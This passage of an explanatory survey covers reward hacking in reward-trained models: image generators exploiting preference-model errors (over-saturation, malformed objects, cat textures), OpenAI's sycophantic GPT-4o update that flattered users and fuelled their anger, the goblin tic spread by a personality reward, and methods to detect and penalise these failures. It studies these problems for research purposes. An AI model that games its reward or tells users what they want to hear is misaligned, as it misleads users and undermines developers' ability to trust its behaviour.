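Google used a mix of rewards, as well as human raters, for TranslateGemma, a family of open translation models. The *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026) lists five rewards, including MetricX, chrF and a judge of naturalness. Google had also used MetricX to choose the best of 128 translations for the imitation data, so the metric influenced the model twice. For the largest model, the average MetricX error fell from 4.04 to 3.09, and COMET22, which was not a reward, rose from 83.1 to 84.4.

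Professional translators found fewer or less serious errors than in the original Gemma 3 model for seven of ten language pairs. The two pairs with German as the target showed no improvement, although the MetricX error for English to German had dropped by 27% on a different test set. For Japanese to English, the error score rose from 11.6 to 13.4 because the model mistranslated more names. In 2022, Amrhein and Sennrich had already used MBR re-ranking to show that COMET, another learned metric, was insensitive to numbers and names.

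## Image generators trained on preference scores

An image is a grid of numbers that can be changed by tiny amounts, unlike the discrete tokens a translation system produces. Many image reward models are neural networks whose scores respond smoothly to such changes. Developers can therefore train an image generator either by treating the reward model as a black box, as in the earlier sections, or by following its gradient.

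### From noise to image

Most image generators are diffusion or flow models, which start from random noise and turn it into a picture over a few dozen steps. They first learn by imitation. For a flow model, training takes an image $y$ from the dataset and random noise $\varepsilon$ of the same size, and mixes them in a random proportion $t$ between 0 and 1:

$$z_t = (1-t)\,y + t\,\varepsilon.$$

The network receives $z_t$, $t$ and the prompt. It learns to predict $\varepsilon - y$, the direction from the image to the noise (*LaDi-RL*, 2026). To make an image, the sampler starts with pure noise at $t = 1$ and takes small steps in the opposite direction until $t = 0$. In a diffusion model, the network instead predicts the noise in a noisy image, and the sampler often adds a little fresh noise after each step.

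### Treating the steps as decisions

The reward gradient from the first section requires the probability of the finished output. For a diffusion model nobody can compute it, because countless paths from noise lead to the same image. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, avoided the problem by treating each step as a separate decision. The network predicts a mean $\mu_\theta$ for the next, slightly cleaner image, and the sampler draws that image from a normal distribution around the mean with a fixed spread $s_t$. With $z_T$ for the initial noise and $z_0 = y$ for the finished image, the gradient becomes

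$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\hat r(x,y)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(z_{t-1}|z_t,x)\Big], \qquad \log p_\theta(z_{t-1}|z_t,x) = -\frac{\|z_{t-1}-\mu_\theta(z_t,x,t)\|^2}{2s_t^2} + \text{const.}$$

Raising the log-probability of a step means moving the predicted mean towards the image that the sampler drew. If the random noise added along a path led to an above-average score, training shifts the network's predictions in the direction of that noise.

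Denoising diffusion policy optimisation (DDPO) trains an image generator using only a score for each finished image, so even file size can serve as the reward. When Black and colleagues rewarded small files, the generator removed backgrounds and smoothed what remained. They also used rewards from the LAION aesthetic predictor, a model that estimates how people would rate an image from 1 to 10. The highest-rated images in the predictor's training data were mostly artworks, and the generator switched from naturalistic animals to artistic drawings. In another experiment, a vision-language model described each image, and the reward measured how well the description matched the prompt. Images followed prompts such as "a dolphin riding a bike" much better, but nearly all became more cartoon-like or artistic, perhaps because the vision-language model recognised simple cartoons more easily. Black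 and colleagues left over-optimisation to future work.

Flow models need one more change because the path is fixed once the sampler has drawn the initial noise, leaving no random decisions to reinforce. *Principled RL for Flow Matching Emerges from the Chunk-level Policy Optimization* (2025) explains that *Flow-GRPO* (2025) replaces the fixed path with an equivalent random one. *Flow-GRPO* then applies GRPO, giving every step in generating an image the same advantage.

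### Following the reward model's gradient

Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, used the chain rule instead:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \hat r(x,y) = \left(\frac{\partial y}{\partial \theta}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_y\, \hat r(x,y).$$

The factor $\nabla_y \hat r$ gives how much a small increase in each number in the image would raise the predicted reward. The other factor carries this back through the sampling steps to the generator's parameters. Backpropagating through all 50 steps made the gradients explode, and backpropagating through only the last one worked better. With the aesthetic predictor as the reward, this method, DRaFT, learned more than 200 times faster than DDPO. The images improved at first, but the generator ended up producing very similar high-scoring pictures, much as the English-to-German system had ended up producing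 hotel reviews.

The same gradient is the standard tool for making adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels them. Many tiny changes add up if they all push the score in the same direction. A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels consists of 786,432 numbers. If each number affects the score equally, changing all of them slightly in the right directions raises the score about 887 times as much as a typical random change of the same size. The ratio is the square root of 786,432, because the effects of random changes mostly cancel.

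Part of the image gradient comes from the reward model's errors, so each update also moves the generator towards images that the reward model overrates more. Clark and colleagues showed the link to adversarial examples by rewarding a generator for a classifier's confidence that its images showed a cat. For prompts such as "mouse" or "bear", the generator kept the animal's shape mostly unchanged but gave it cat-like textures.

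DDPO estimates the gradient of the same kind of average score, so it can exploit these errors too. However, it finds them only through random variation among samples, which is slower and may miss errors that only a precisely coordinated change would trigger. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier group that suspected gradient-based training was more prone to reward hacking for this reason, but its own experiments show that black-box training also leads to reward hacking.

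### Different rewards, different faults

Hong and colleagues trained Janus-Pro, which generates an image token by token like a language model and is not a diffusion model. They used four rewards:

- **HPS**, a model of human preferences between images, led to vivid backgrounds and over-saturated colours. The run's scores began to collapse shortly after 1,200 steps.
- **Grounding DINO**, an object detector that checks for the things named in the prompt, led to simple scenes centred on objects, with less variety and realism.
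- **ORM**, a language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt, had much the same effect as the object detector.
- **HPS and Grounding DINO together** gave steadier gains, but the images were still over-saturated.

All four rewards also led to structural faults, such as distorted tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. To find out why, the researchers collected 202 pairs of images in which people had marked one image as free of such faults and the other as faulty. HPS scored the clean image higher in 53% of pairs, and the aesthetic predictor did so in only 42%. Grounding DINO gave both images the same score in 143 pairs. The best existing reward model, ImageReward, reached 68%, with ties counted as half. Training on these scores therefore does little to discourage malformed objects.

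The researchers therefore added an artefact detector as a second reward. They asked a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters whether an image contained unrealistic artefacts, and used its probability of answering "no" as the score. They improved the question's wording through an automatic search that used about 200 labelled images. The detector scored 80% on the pairs. The table shows its effect on ratings by GPT-4o, on a scale from 0 to 1, for Janus-Pro models with 1 and 7 billion parameters.

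| Reward | Realism, 1 billion: without → with detector | Aesthetics, 1 billion | Realism, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward training | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.55 |
| HPS | 0.45 → 0.58 | 0.61 → 0.55 | 0.47 → 0.66 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.41 → 0.56 | 0.44 → 0.51 | 0.52 → 0.63 |
| ORM | 0.48 → 0.56 | 0.51 → 0.51 | 0.58 → 0.64 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.48 → 0.58 | 0.60 → 0.52 | 0.57 → 0.65 |

Realism improved in every case, though aesthetics fell somewhat in the two runs that used HPS. But by GPT-4o's ratings, every reward had already made the smaller model's images more realistic without the detector. The larger model's images had become less realistic only with HPS or Grounding DINO alone. The detector is also a learned model that ranked about a fifth of the pairs wrongly, and longer training might exploit its errors too.

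### The same preferences, different biases

Different training data could explain why HPS and an object detector produce different faults. *DiT-Reward* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared two reward models trained on the same mixture of human comparisons. HPSv3 is built on a vision-language model, and DiT-Reward on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, an image generator. They were almost equally accurate on two sets of held-out comparisons, at 76.9% and 77.6% on the newer set and 85.4% and 85.6% on the older.

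The researchers then used Flow-GRPO to train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large against each reward model, HPSv3 and DiT-Reward, with matching settings, including a weak KL penalty. Training against HPSv3 led to strong saturation and contrast, sometimes with implausible colours and shapes. Training against DiT-Reward preserved the overall structure better, but could produce muted colours, faces where none belonged, and images that followed the prompt less closely. Both eventually led to rigid, front-facing subjects and invented details that accumulated.

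GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash rated the images every 60 steps. GPT-5's ratings over 18 checkpoints averaged 7.41 out of 10 for the generator trained with DiT-Reward and 7.18 for the one trained with HPSv3, compared with 7.29 before training. DiT-Reward's score for the generator trained with it kept rising after both judges' ratings had peaked. Visible reward hacking appeared in both runs around step 1,020.

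Yang and colleagues suggest that the image generator represents visual structure better and the vision-language model interprets instructions better. This remains a guess because there was only one training run per reward model. But the result does show that reward models with similar accuracy on human comparisons can make quite different errors, so a developer who checks only that accuracy won't know which errors to expect.

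### How researchers detect the damage

These studies have no gold reward model like the one in OpenAI's experiments. The most common check is whether other reward models' scores fall while the score used for training rises. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern in a generator trained only on CLIP, which measures how well an image matches its text. After 400 steps, the CLIP score had risen by 7.3%, while two preference scores had fallen by 2.8% and 4.4%.

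Averages can hide such conflicts. When Ba and colleagues trained a generator on HPS alone, the average rose on five of the seven scores they tracked. Although 88% of the images improved on HPS, only 8.0% beat the original generator's images on each of four scores, a share they call the joint domination rate. Four unrelated scores would all be higher for the new image by chance 6.25% of the time, so there was little sign of broad improvement.

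As with translation metrics, comparing scores cannot reveal a fault that they all miss. This is a real danger, since six of the eight existing reward models that Hong and colleagues tested on 202 pairs recognised artefacts with an accuracy within about ten percentage points of chance.

Researchers also measure diversity, usually as the average distance, in a vision network's feature space, between images generated from the same prompt. This reveals when a generator makes nearly the same picture every time, but images malformed in different ways can still count as diverse.

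Vision-language models can check images directly for visible faults. When Ba and colleagues used GPT-4o to detect reward hacking, it agreed with human experts on 90.5% of 200 examples, but these covered known kinds of fault, and it may miss new ones. Human ratings are the most direct evidence, but the studies that collected them used only 10 to 17 people. People who compare images quickly may also favour vivid colours, which preference models learned to reward because they were trained on similar choices.

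### GARDO: penalising only suspicious images

Clark and colleagues tried a KL penalty and early stopping to limit reward hacking, but preferred to scale down the weight changes after training, which moves the generator partway back to its original state. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) keeps the KL penalty but argues against applying it to every image. If the reward model ranks two images correctly, there is no error to guard against, and the penalty only slows learning. The penalty also discourages good images that the original generator seldom produced.

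GARDO makes three changes. First, it penalizes only images that the trained reward ranks much higher than other reward models do. For each image, it computes the share of the batch that the image outscores on the trained reward, then subtracts the average of the same share under the aesthetic predictor and ImageReward. An image that outscores 95% of the batch on the trained reward but only 20% and 30% on the other two gets a value of 0.70. The penalty applies to the images with the highest values, about 10% of the batch.

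It also replaces the reference generator with the current one after at most 100 steps, or sooner if the divergence passes a threshold. Ackermann and colleagues used similar resets for language models. Finally, it multiplies each positive advantage by the image's distance from its nearest neighbour in the group, so that unusual good images count for more.

He and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for 2,000 steps on GenEval, an automatic test of whether an image contains the right objects in the right number, colour and position. The other columns show measures that GARDO did not use as rewards.

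| Training | GenEval | PickScore | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 22.4 | 9.7 | 21.8 |
| No penalty | 0.94 | 22.1 | 6.9 | 15.9 |
| KL penalty on every image | 0.81 | 22.5 | 10.2 | 21.7 |
| GARDO without the diversity factor | 0.95 | 22.1 | 8.6 | 20.0 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 22.3 | 9.3 | 25.0 |

GARDO learned the task as well as training without a penalty did, and it avoided most of the damage. The ordinary penalty still gave better scores on both preference models, so GARDO reduced the trade-off between task performance and preference scores but did not remove it. GARDO came closer to achieving both when the reward was the accuracy of text inside the image. After 600 steps, its accuracy was 0.92 and its HPSv3 score was 9.75, compared with 0.86 and 9.89 under the ordinary penalty.

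GARDO also did well with a different training algorithm, DiffusionNFT. After 400 steps it reached 0.95 on GenEval and 12.2 on HPSv3, while an ordinary penalty needed 1,200 steps to reach 0.90 and left HPSv3 at 10.0. Diversity still fell from 21.8 to 14.6.

The main experiments used rule-based tests as rewards, and only an additional experiment, on the larger Flux.1-dev model, used a learned preference model. The table omits the aesthetic predictor and ImageReward because GARDO uses both to decide which images to penalise, although the paper counts them among its unseen measures. If those two models share an error with the trained reward, GARDO would not penalise images that exploit it. Because the reference model is updated during training, nothing would then limit how far the generator could drift from its original state.

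### Using gradients from a flattened reward

Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, start from the similarity to adversarial examples. If a tiny change to an image greatly raises its score, the gain is probably not a real improvement. They therefore replace the score with the lowest score among all images within a small distance $\rho$:

$$\tilde r(x,y) = \min_{\|\delta\|\le\rho} \hat r(x,y+\delta) \approx \hat r\!\left(x,\; y - \rho\,\frac{\nabla_y \hat r}{\|\nabla_y \hat r\|}\right) \approx \hat r(x,y) - \rho\,\|\nabla_y \hat r\|.$$

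Kim and Sim compute the middle expression. They shift the finished image slightly in the direction that lowers its score fastest, then take the training gradient at the shifted image. The last expression shows that, for small $\rho$, this amounts to penalizing the generator for steep slopes in the reward. Ackermann and colleagues' gradient penalty rests on a similar idea. Kim and Sim also shift the generator's parameters in the direction that lowers the reward before computing each update. The reward model needs no retraining.

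To test the idea, they trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2 with DRaFT and measured how far the score dropped under the worst small change to an image. This drop, called sharpness, correlated at −0.80 with PickScore and −0.67 with ImageReward during training. These correlations are weaker evidence than they appear, because two measures that drift steadily during one run will correlate whether or not one causes the other.

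The effect on training is better evidence. On the DrawBench prompts, training with a version of DRaFT raised the HPSv2.1 score from 24.02 to 25.59 but lowered PickScore from 21.02 to 20.96, a mild sign of reward hacking. With the flattened reward, HPSv2.1 rose to 26.67 and PickScore to 21.12. ImageReward rose from −0.15 to −0.06 without flattening and to 0.04 with it. Flattening also improved all three scores when Kim and Sim added it to other gradient-based methods and larger generators, though the gains on Stable Diffusion 3 were small.

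It is less clear whether these gains come from preventing reward hacking. If flattening only blocked false gains, the trained score would probably rise more slowly, but it consistently ended higher. With a related method, AlignProp, it went from about 25 to 32 on another set of prompts. Flattening may therefore also improve the optimisation itself. Kim and Sim also asked 17 people to compare images, but they treat that study as supporting evidence because it is too small for definite conclusions.

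## Two faults in ChatGPT traced to reward signals: flattery and goblins

OpenAI traced two faults in ChatGPT to its reward signals. An update in April 2025 made the chatbot flatter its users, and from November 2025 OpenAI's models mentioned goblins more and more often. OpenAI explains the flattery only tentatively but has much more specific evidence about the goblins.

### A reward based on users' ratings

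On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it told users what they seemed to want to hear. Besides flattering them, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

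The fullest account is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025). OpenAI trains its chat models first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning on several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. The relative weights of these signals shape the model's behaviour. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies.

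OpenAI's "early assessment" is that each of these changes may have contributed. It believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings sometimes favour agreeable replies, so they probably amplified the shift. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect. OpenAI reports no training run without the thumbs reward, so we don't know how much that reward contributed.

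The update probably strengthened a tendency that GPT-4o already had. OpenAI staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in the model for a while. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a reprinted New York Times investigation, dates one of the first signs to March, when Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders were receiving puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had.

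Before the launch, the model did well on fixed sets of test prompts, and the small share of users who were given it in A/B tests seemed to like it. No test in the launch process measured sycophancy. Some of the expert testers who chat with each new model said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy. These impressions were OpenAI's only reason to hold back the update. It launched the update anyway, and later called this the wrong decision.

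The A/B tests were also a weaker check than they appeared. They measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so they partly measured what the new reward had trained the model to achieve. Translation researchers have the same problem when they judge a system by a metric that shares errors with its reward.

By Sunday 27 April, two days after completing the release, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its launch process and committed to blocking launches over behavioural problems even when A/B tests look good.

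### Goblins

The second fault was harmless, but OpenAI could trace it more precisely. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) begins with GPT-5.1, released in November 2025. Users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI looked for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them in the search. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. No evaluation score had dropped, no training statistic had jumped, and the increases did not look alarming at the time.

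Mentions of creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4, especially among users who had selected the "Nerdy" personality, whose system prompt asked for a playful, enthusiastic mentor who undercuts pretension. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so the word was about 78 times as frequent per response with Nerdy as without it. If the model had simply picked up a fashion from the internet, the mentions would have been spread more evenly across responses.

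The prompt explained some of the whimsy, but OpenAI suspected that training was amplifying it. Staff used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs generated during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score the outputs with these words higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

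OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but the model also mentioned creatures without that prompt. The researchers found that mentions rose during training by nearly the same proportion with and without it. The model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so an update that makes a word more probable under one prompt can make it more probable under others. The Nerdy reward did not discourage this because it was not applied to answers under other prompts.

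The habit also spread through supervised fine-tuning, because developers often reuse a model's own outputs as training examples. In the loop OpenAI describes, the reward favours a playful style, some of the rewarded outputs contain the tic, and the tic becomes more frequent. Outputs containing it then enter the fine-tuning data and make the model even more likely to produce it. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

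Removing a faulty reward does not undo its effects once they have entered the imitation data. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, deleted the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It never had a Nerdy option, yet it mentioned creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI resorted to adding an instruction to Codex. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction: "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons", or other creatures, unless clearly relevant.

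The audit is good evidence that the reward favoured creature words. The evidence for the loop is more circumstantial. Goblins appeared in the fine-tuning data, but we can't tell how much of the increase they caused, because OpenAI reports no comparison with an otherwise identical model trained on filtered data.

### Which behaviours increase under reward training

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when reward training makes a behaviour more common. Their result applies to goblins as well as to flattery. Let $g(x,y)$ be 1 if an output shows the behaviour and 0 otherwise. They start from the penalised optimum, which multiplies each reference probability by $w = e^{\hat r/\lambda}$ and divides by $Z = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[w]$. The behaviour's share of outputs under this optimum is

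$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[g\,w]}{Z}.$$

To find the change, subtract the original share, written as $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[g]\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[w]/Z$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[g] = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[g\,w]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[g]\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[w]}{Z} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}\big(g,\;e^{\hat r/\lambda}\big)}{Z}.$$

The behaviour increases exactly when it covaries with $e^{\hat r/\lambda}$ among the reference generator's outputs. Let $p$ be its original share, and let $m_1$ and $m_0$ be the average of $e^{\hat r/\lambda}$ over outputs with and without it. The change is then

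$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1-m_0)}{Z}, \qquad Z = p\,m_1+(1-p)\,m_0.$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is zero if the reference generator always or never shows the behaviour. A model that is sure of a fact whatever the user believes therefore has little sycophancy for training to amplify. When optimisation is weak, $\lambda$ is large and $e^{\hat r/\lambda}$ is close to $1+\hat r/\lambda$, which simplifies the change to

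$$\frac{p(1-p)}{\lambda}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\hat r \mid g=1]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\hat r \mid g=0]\Big).$$

In this case only the difference in mean predicted reward matters. If outputs with the behaviour score higher on average, it becomes more common.

This makes OpenAI's remark about a weakened primary signal easier to interpret. If the total reward is a weighted sum of several signals, the gap in mean total reward between agreeing and correcting answers is the same weighted sum of the gaps on each signal. Suppose that agreeing answers score 1 point lower than correcting ones on the primary signal and 2 points higher on users' ratings. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the total gap is −0.7, so training reduces agreement. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, it is +0.2, so training increases agreement, although only the weights have changed. These numbers are invented to illustrate how changes that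 look harmless separately could together make training favor agreement.

The formula also suggests why the goblins were easy to overlook. Suppose that one output in 1,000 contains a creature word, and that the word always adds 1 point to an otherwise typical score. At $\lambda = 0.5$, training multiplies the odds of such an output by $e^2$, or about 7.4. But more than 99% of outputs still contain no creature word, and the averages that developers watch barely change.

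Best-of-n has a similar formula. Let $U(y)$ be the share of the reference generator's outputs that score no higher than $y$, and assume there are no ties. By the rank density in the first section, best-of-n multiplies the probability of $y$ by $n\,U(y)^{n-1}$. These multipliers average 1 under $\pi_0$, and the same subtraction as before gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{best-of-}n}[g]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[g] = n\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}\big(g,\;U^{\,n-1}\big).$$

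For $n=2$ this equals $p(1-p)(2q-1)$, where $q$ is the probability that a random output with the behaviour outscores a random output without it. Choosing the higher-scoring of two outputs therefore makes the behaviour more common whenever $q > 1/2$, even if the differences in score are small.

### From labellers' choices to a preference for agreement

Optimisation can amplify a gap in predicted reward, which Shapira and colleagues trace to labellers' comparisons of answers. In the Bradley–Terry formula, the first answer's score minus the second's is the log-odds that a labeller prefers the first. If labellers' choices fit the formula and the reward model learns them perfectly, the mean reward gap between agreeing and correcting answers equals the average log-odds that labellers prefer the agreeing one.

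Agreeing answers can win most comparisons with corrections and still have a lower average score, because scores are measured in log-odds. Suppose that four-fifths of agreeing answers are plausible and beat a correction 65% of the time, while the rest are blatantly wrong and win only 5% of the time. Agreement then wins 53% of all comparisons. If corrections score 0, the plausible agreeing answers score 0.62 and the blatantly wrong ones −2.94, which gives a mean of −0.09. Very weak optimisation therefore makes agreement slightly rarer. At $\lambda = 1$, however, training nearly eliminates the blatantly wrong answers and favours the plausible ones, so agreement rises from 50% of outputs to 60%. Best-of-2 raises it to 65%. Whether agreement becomes more or less common can therefore depend on how hard the developer optimises.

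Real choices may not fit the formula. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which the average log-odds favour agreement but the fitted scores favour correction. They also prove that the link still holds if the labellers' bias is large enough compared with the reward model's error.

Labellers may favour agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. If the second reason matters, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but do not test it. In ChatGPT, the user who asked the question also gives the thumbs rating, so if the conjecture is right, thumbs ratings are a riskier source of reward than comparisons by independent labellers.

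### Testing the prediction on mistaken users

To find out how often reward models favour agreement, Shapira and colleagues added a sign of the user's opinion to factual questions. In some prompts the user suggests a wrong answer, for instance by asking whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and hesitantly guessing that it can. In others the user challenges the model's first answer and asks whether it is sure.

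For each prompt, they generated 64 answers with an instruction to support the user's view and 64 with an instruction to be accurate. Three public reward models, with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, scored all 128 answers. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher mean score. This share was similar for all three reward models, and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. The reward models favoured correcting the user on most prompts, but on the rest, training would push the generator towards agreeing.

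Some of this gap may come from style. The two instructions could produce answers that differ in warmth, confidence or length, and the researchers did not control for this. Agreement is also not always a fault. For example, one of their prompts asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue.

They then tested whether the gap predicts how optimisation changes sycophancy. They split the prompts by the sign of the gap and applied best-of-$n$ to a different generator, an imitation-trained Llama 3 model. As $n$ increased, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others, as predicted. A PPO-trained version of the same generator was also more sycophantic than the original, but this is weaker support because it compares only one pair of models.

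### Penalising agreement

If the reward favours agreement with false beliefs, a developer can subtract a fixed amount $c$ from the score of every answer that agrees. This multiplies the weight of agreeing answers by $e^{-c/\lambda}$. To keep agreement at its original share, the average weights of the two groups must be equal, so $m_1e^{-c/\lambda}=m_0$ and

$$c = \lambda\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}.$$

If $m_1$ is already below $m_0$, no penalty is needed. In the example with the blatantly wrong answers, the penalty at $\lambda=1$ is 0.40. Shapira and colleagues prove that this correction gives the generator closest in KL divergence to the unpenalised optimum, among all those that agree with the user no more often than the reference does.

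They derived this penalty but did not test it in training. It requires a program that detects agreement with a false belief, even when the belief is only implied and the agreement is half-hearted. Such a detector also makes mistakes, and a generator trained against it may learn to exploit them.

The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that, in training its next major model, OpenAI scored responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal. On a fixed set of test conversations, the average sycophancy score was 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o and 0.052 for gpt-5-main, GPT-5's fast version. In early A/B tests, sycophantic responses were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. The new models differ from GPT-4o in many other ways, so these figures do not isolate the effect of the added reward.

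### Auditing a reward with and without a feature

OpenAI's goblin audit closely resembles a measurement of the gap in mean predicted reward. It compared scores for the same task with and without creature words, and found that outputs with them tended to score higher in about three-quarters of datasets. One apparent difference is that the outputs came from models partway through training, whereas the formula uses the reference generator. But Shapira and colleagues also show that at any strength of optimisation,

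$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g]}{\partial(1/\lambda)} = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi^*}(g,\hat r).$$

A positive gap among the current generator's outputs therefore predicts that further optimisation will increase the behaviour. OpenAI published the sign of the gap in each dataset but not its size, so outsiders cannot estimate how fast mentions of goblins should have increased.

We can't tell from the covariance whether the reward model responds to the feature itself. The Nerdy reward may have favoured playful writing in general, which happened to contain goblins. Training would spread goblins in either case, but the remedies differ. Teaching a reward model to ignore creature words does nothing if it is rewarding something else that appears alongside them.

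Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, deliberately produced both situations. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model so that, when a prompt contained "can you", its good answers tended to mention "AI" and its poor ones did not. GPT-4.1 then ranked the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. When two answers had similar content, it chose the one without "AI" 79.4% of the time. But because the better answers tended to contain the word, 41.2% of the training pairs had "AI" only in the chosen answer, and 0.1% had it only in the rejected one.

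After training on these pairs, a reward model scored the version with "AI" higher in 76.9% of new pairs with similar content, with an average score of 5.84 against 5.23 for the version without it. PPO raised the share of answers containing "AI" from 19% to nearly 100%, and best-of-16 raised it from 20% to 60%. The word also became more common when the researchers used outside reward models that had no bias towards it, because this generator's better answers still contained it. The increase stopped when they removed the link between the word and answer quality.

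To separate a feature from whatever accompanies it, researchers compare versions of the same answer with and without the feature. A language model can rewrite an answer to add or remove the feature, but rewriting also changes other things, such as polish or phrasing. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) therefore adds the feature in one rewrite, removes it in a second, and compares the two rewrites, so that both contain the side effects of rewriting.

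Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, applied this method to length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, with 100 questions for each. They tested four open reward models and three commercial language models used as judges, and compared the models' choices with the majority of three human judgements on each pair. The models' choices differed from the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models' choices differed from it more than half the time.

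Human judgements are needed to tell whether a model's strong preference is an error. The reward models chose the version formatted as a list in 89.5% of pairs, but people also liked lists, and the reward models disagreed with them on only about 15% of those pairs. The reward models also chose the flattering version about as often as people did. The commercial judges chose it 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people, so a developer who replaces human labellers with such a judge could make sycophancy worse.

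Bharadwaj and colleagues also tried to repair the reward models by training them further on pairs in which the version with the exaggerated feature was marked as the loser. Average disagreement with people fell only from 39.4% to 32.5%, though the gap between how often models and people chose the exaggerated version roughly halved, from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Accuracy on a general benchmark held steady.

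All these audits require someone to name the feature first. OpenAI checked for mentions of goblins because a researcher had happened to notice some. *RewardExplainer* (2026) trains a model to propose candidate features from the differences between high- and low-scoring answers, then tests each one by changing that feature in an answer and scoring the answer again.

### Predicting the damage before training

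Shapira and colleagues tested their prediction mainly on best-of-n, while *CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested it on robots under full reinforcement learning. The generator produces a robot's movements by removing noise step by step, as an image generator does. The reward model, Robometer, uses eight video frames of an attempt to estimate whether the robot has done what the instruction asked.

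In one simulated task, the robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. Training on Robometer raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points, from 17.2% to 27.4%. It also raised the share of attempts in which the robot opened the upper drawer instead by 10.9 points, from 14.1% to 25.0%. Training on the simulator's own record of how far the middle drawer had opened raised the success rate by 13.9 points and barely changed how often the robot opened the upper drawer instead.

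The usual checks would not have revealed the problem, because the success rate rose and Robometer looked accurate. Among the original generator's attempts, a random success outscored a random failure 85% of the time. But most failures achieved little, which made them easy to recognise. Successes outscored wrong-object failures only 54% of the time.

The mean-reward rule explains why both outcomes increased. Wrong-object failures had a mean score of 0.61, slightly below the 0.64 for successes but far above the overall mean of 0.32, so training replaced low-scoring attempts with both successes and wrong-object failures. The true reward can keep rising while a fault spreads, so a curve of average quality like those in OpenAI's gold-model experiments would not have revealed this one.

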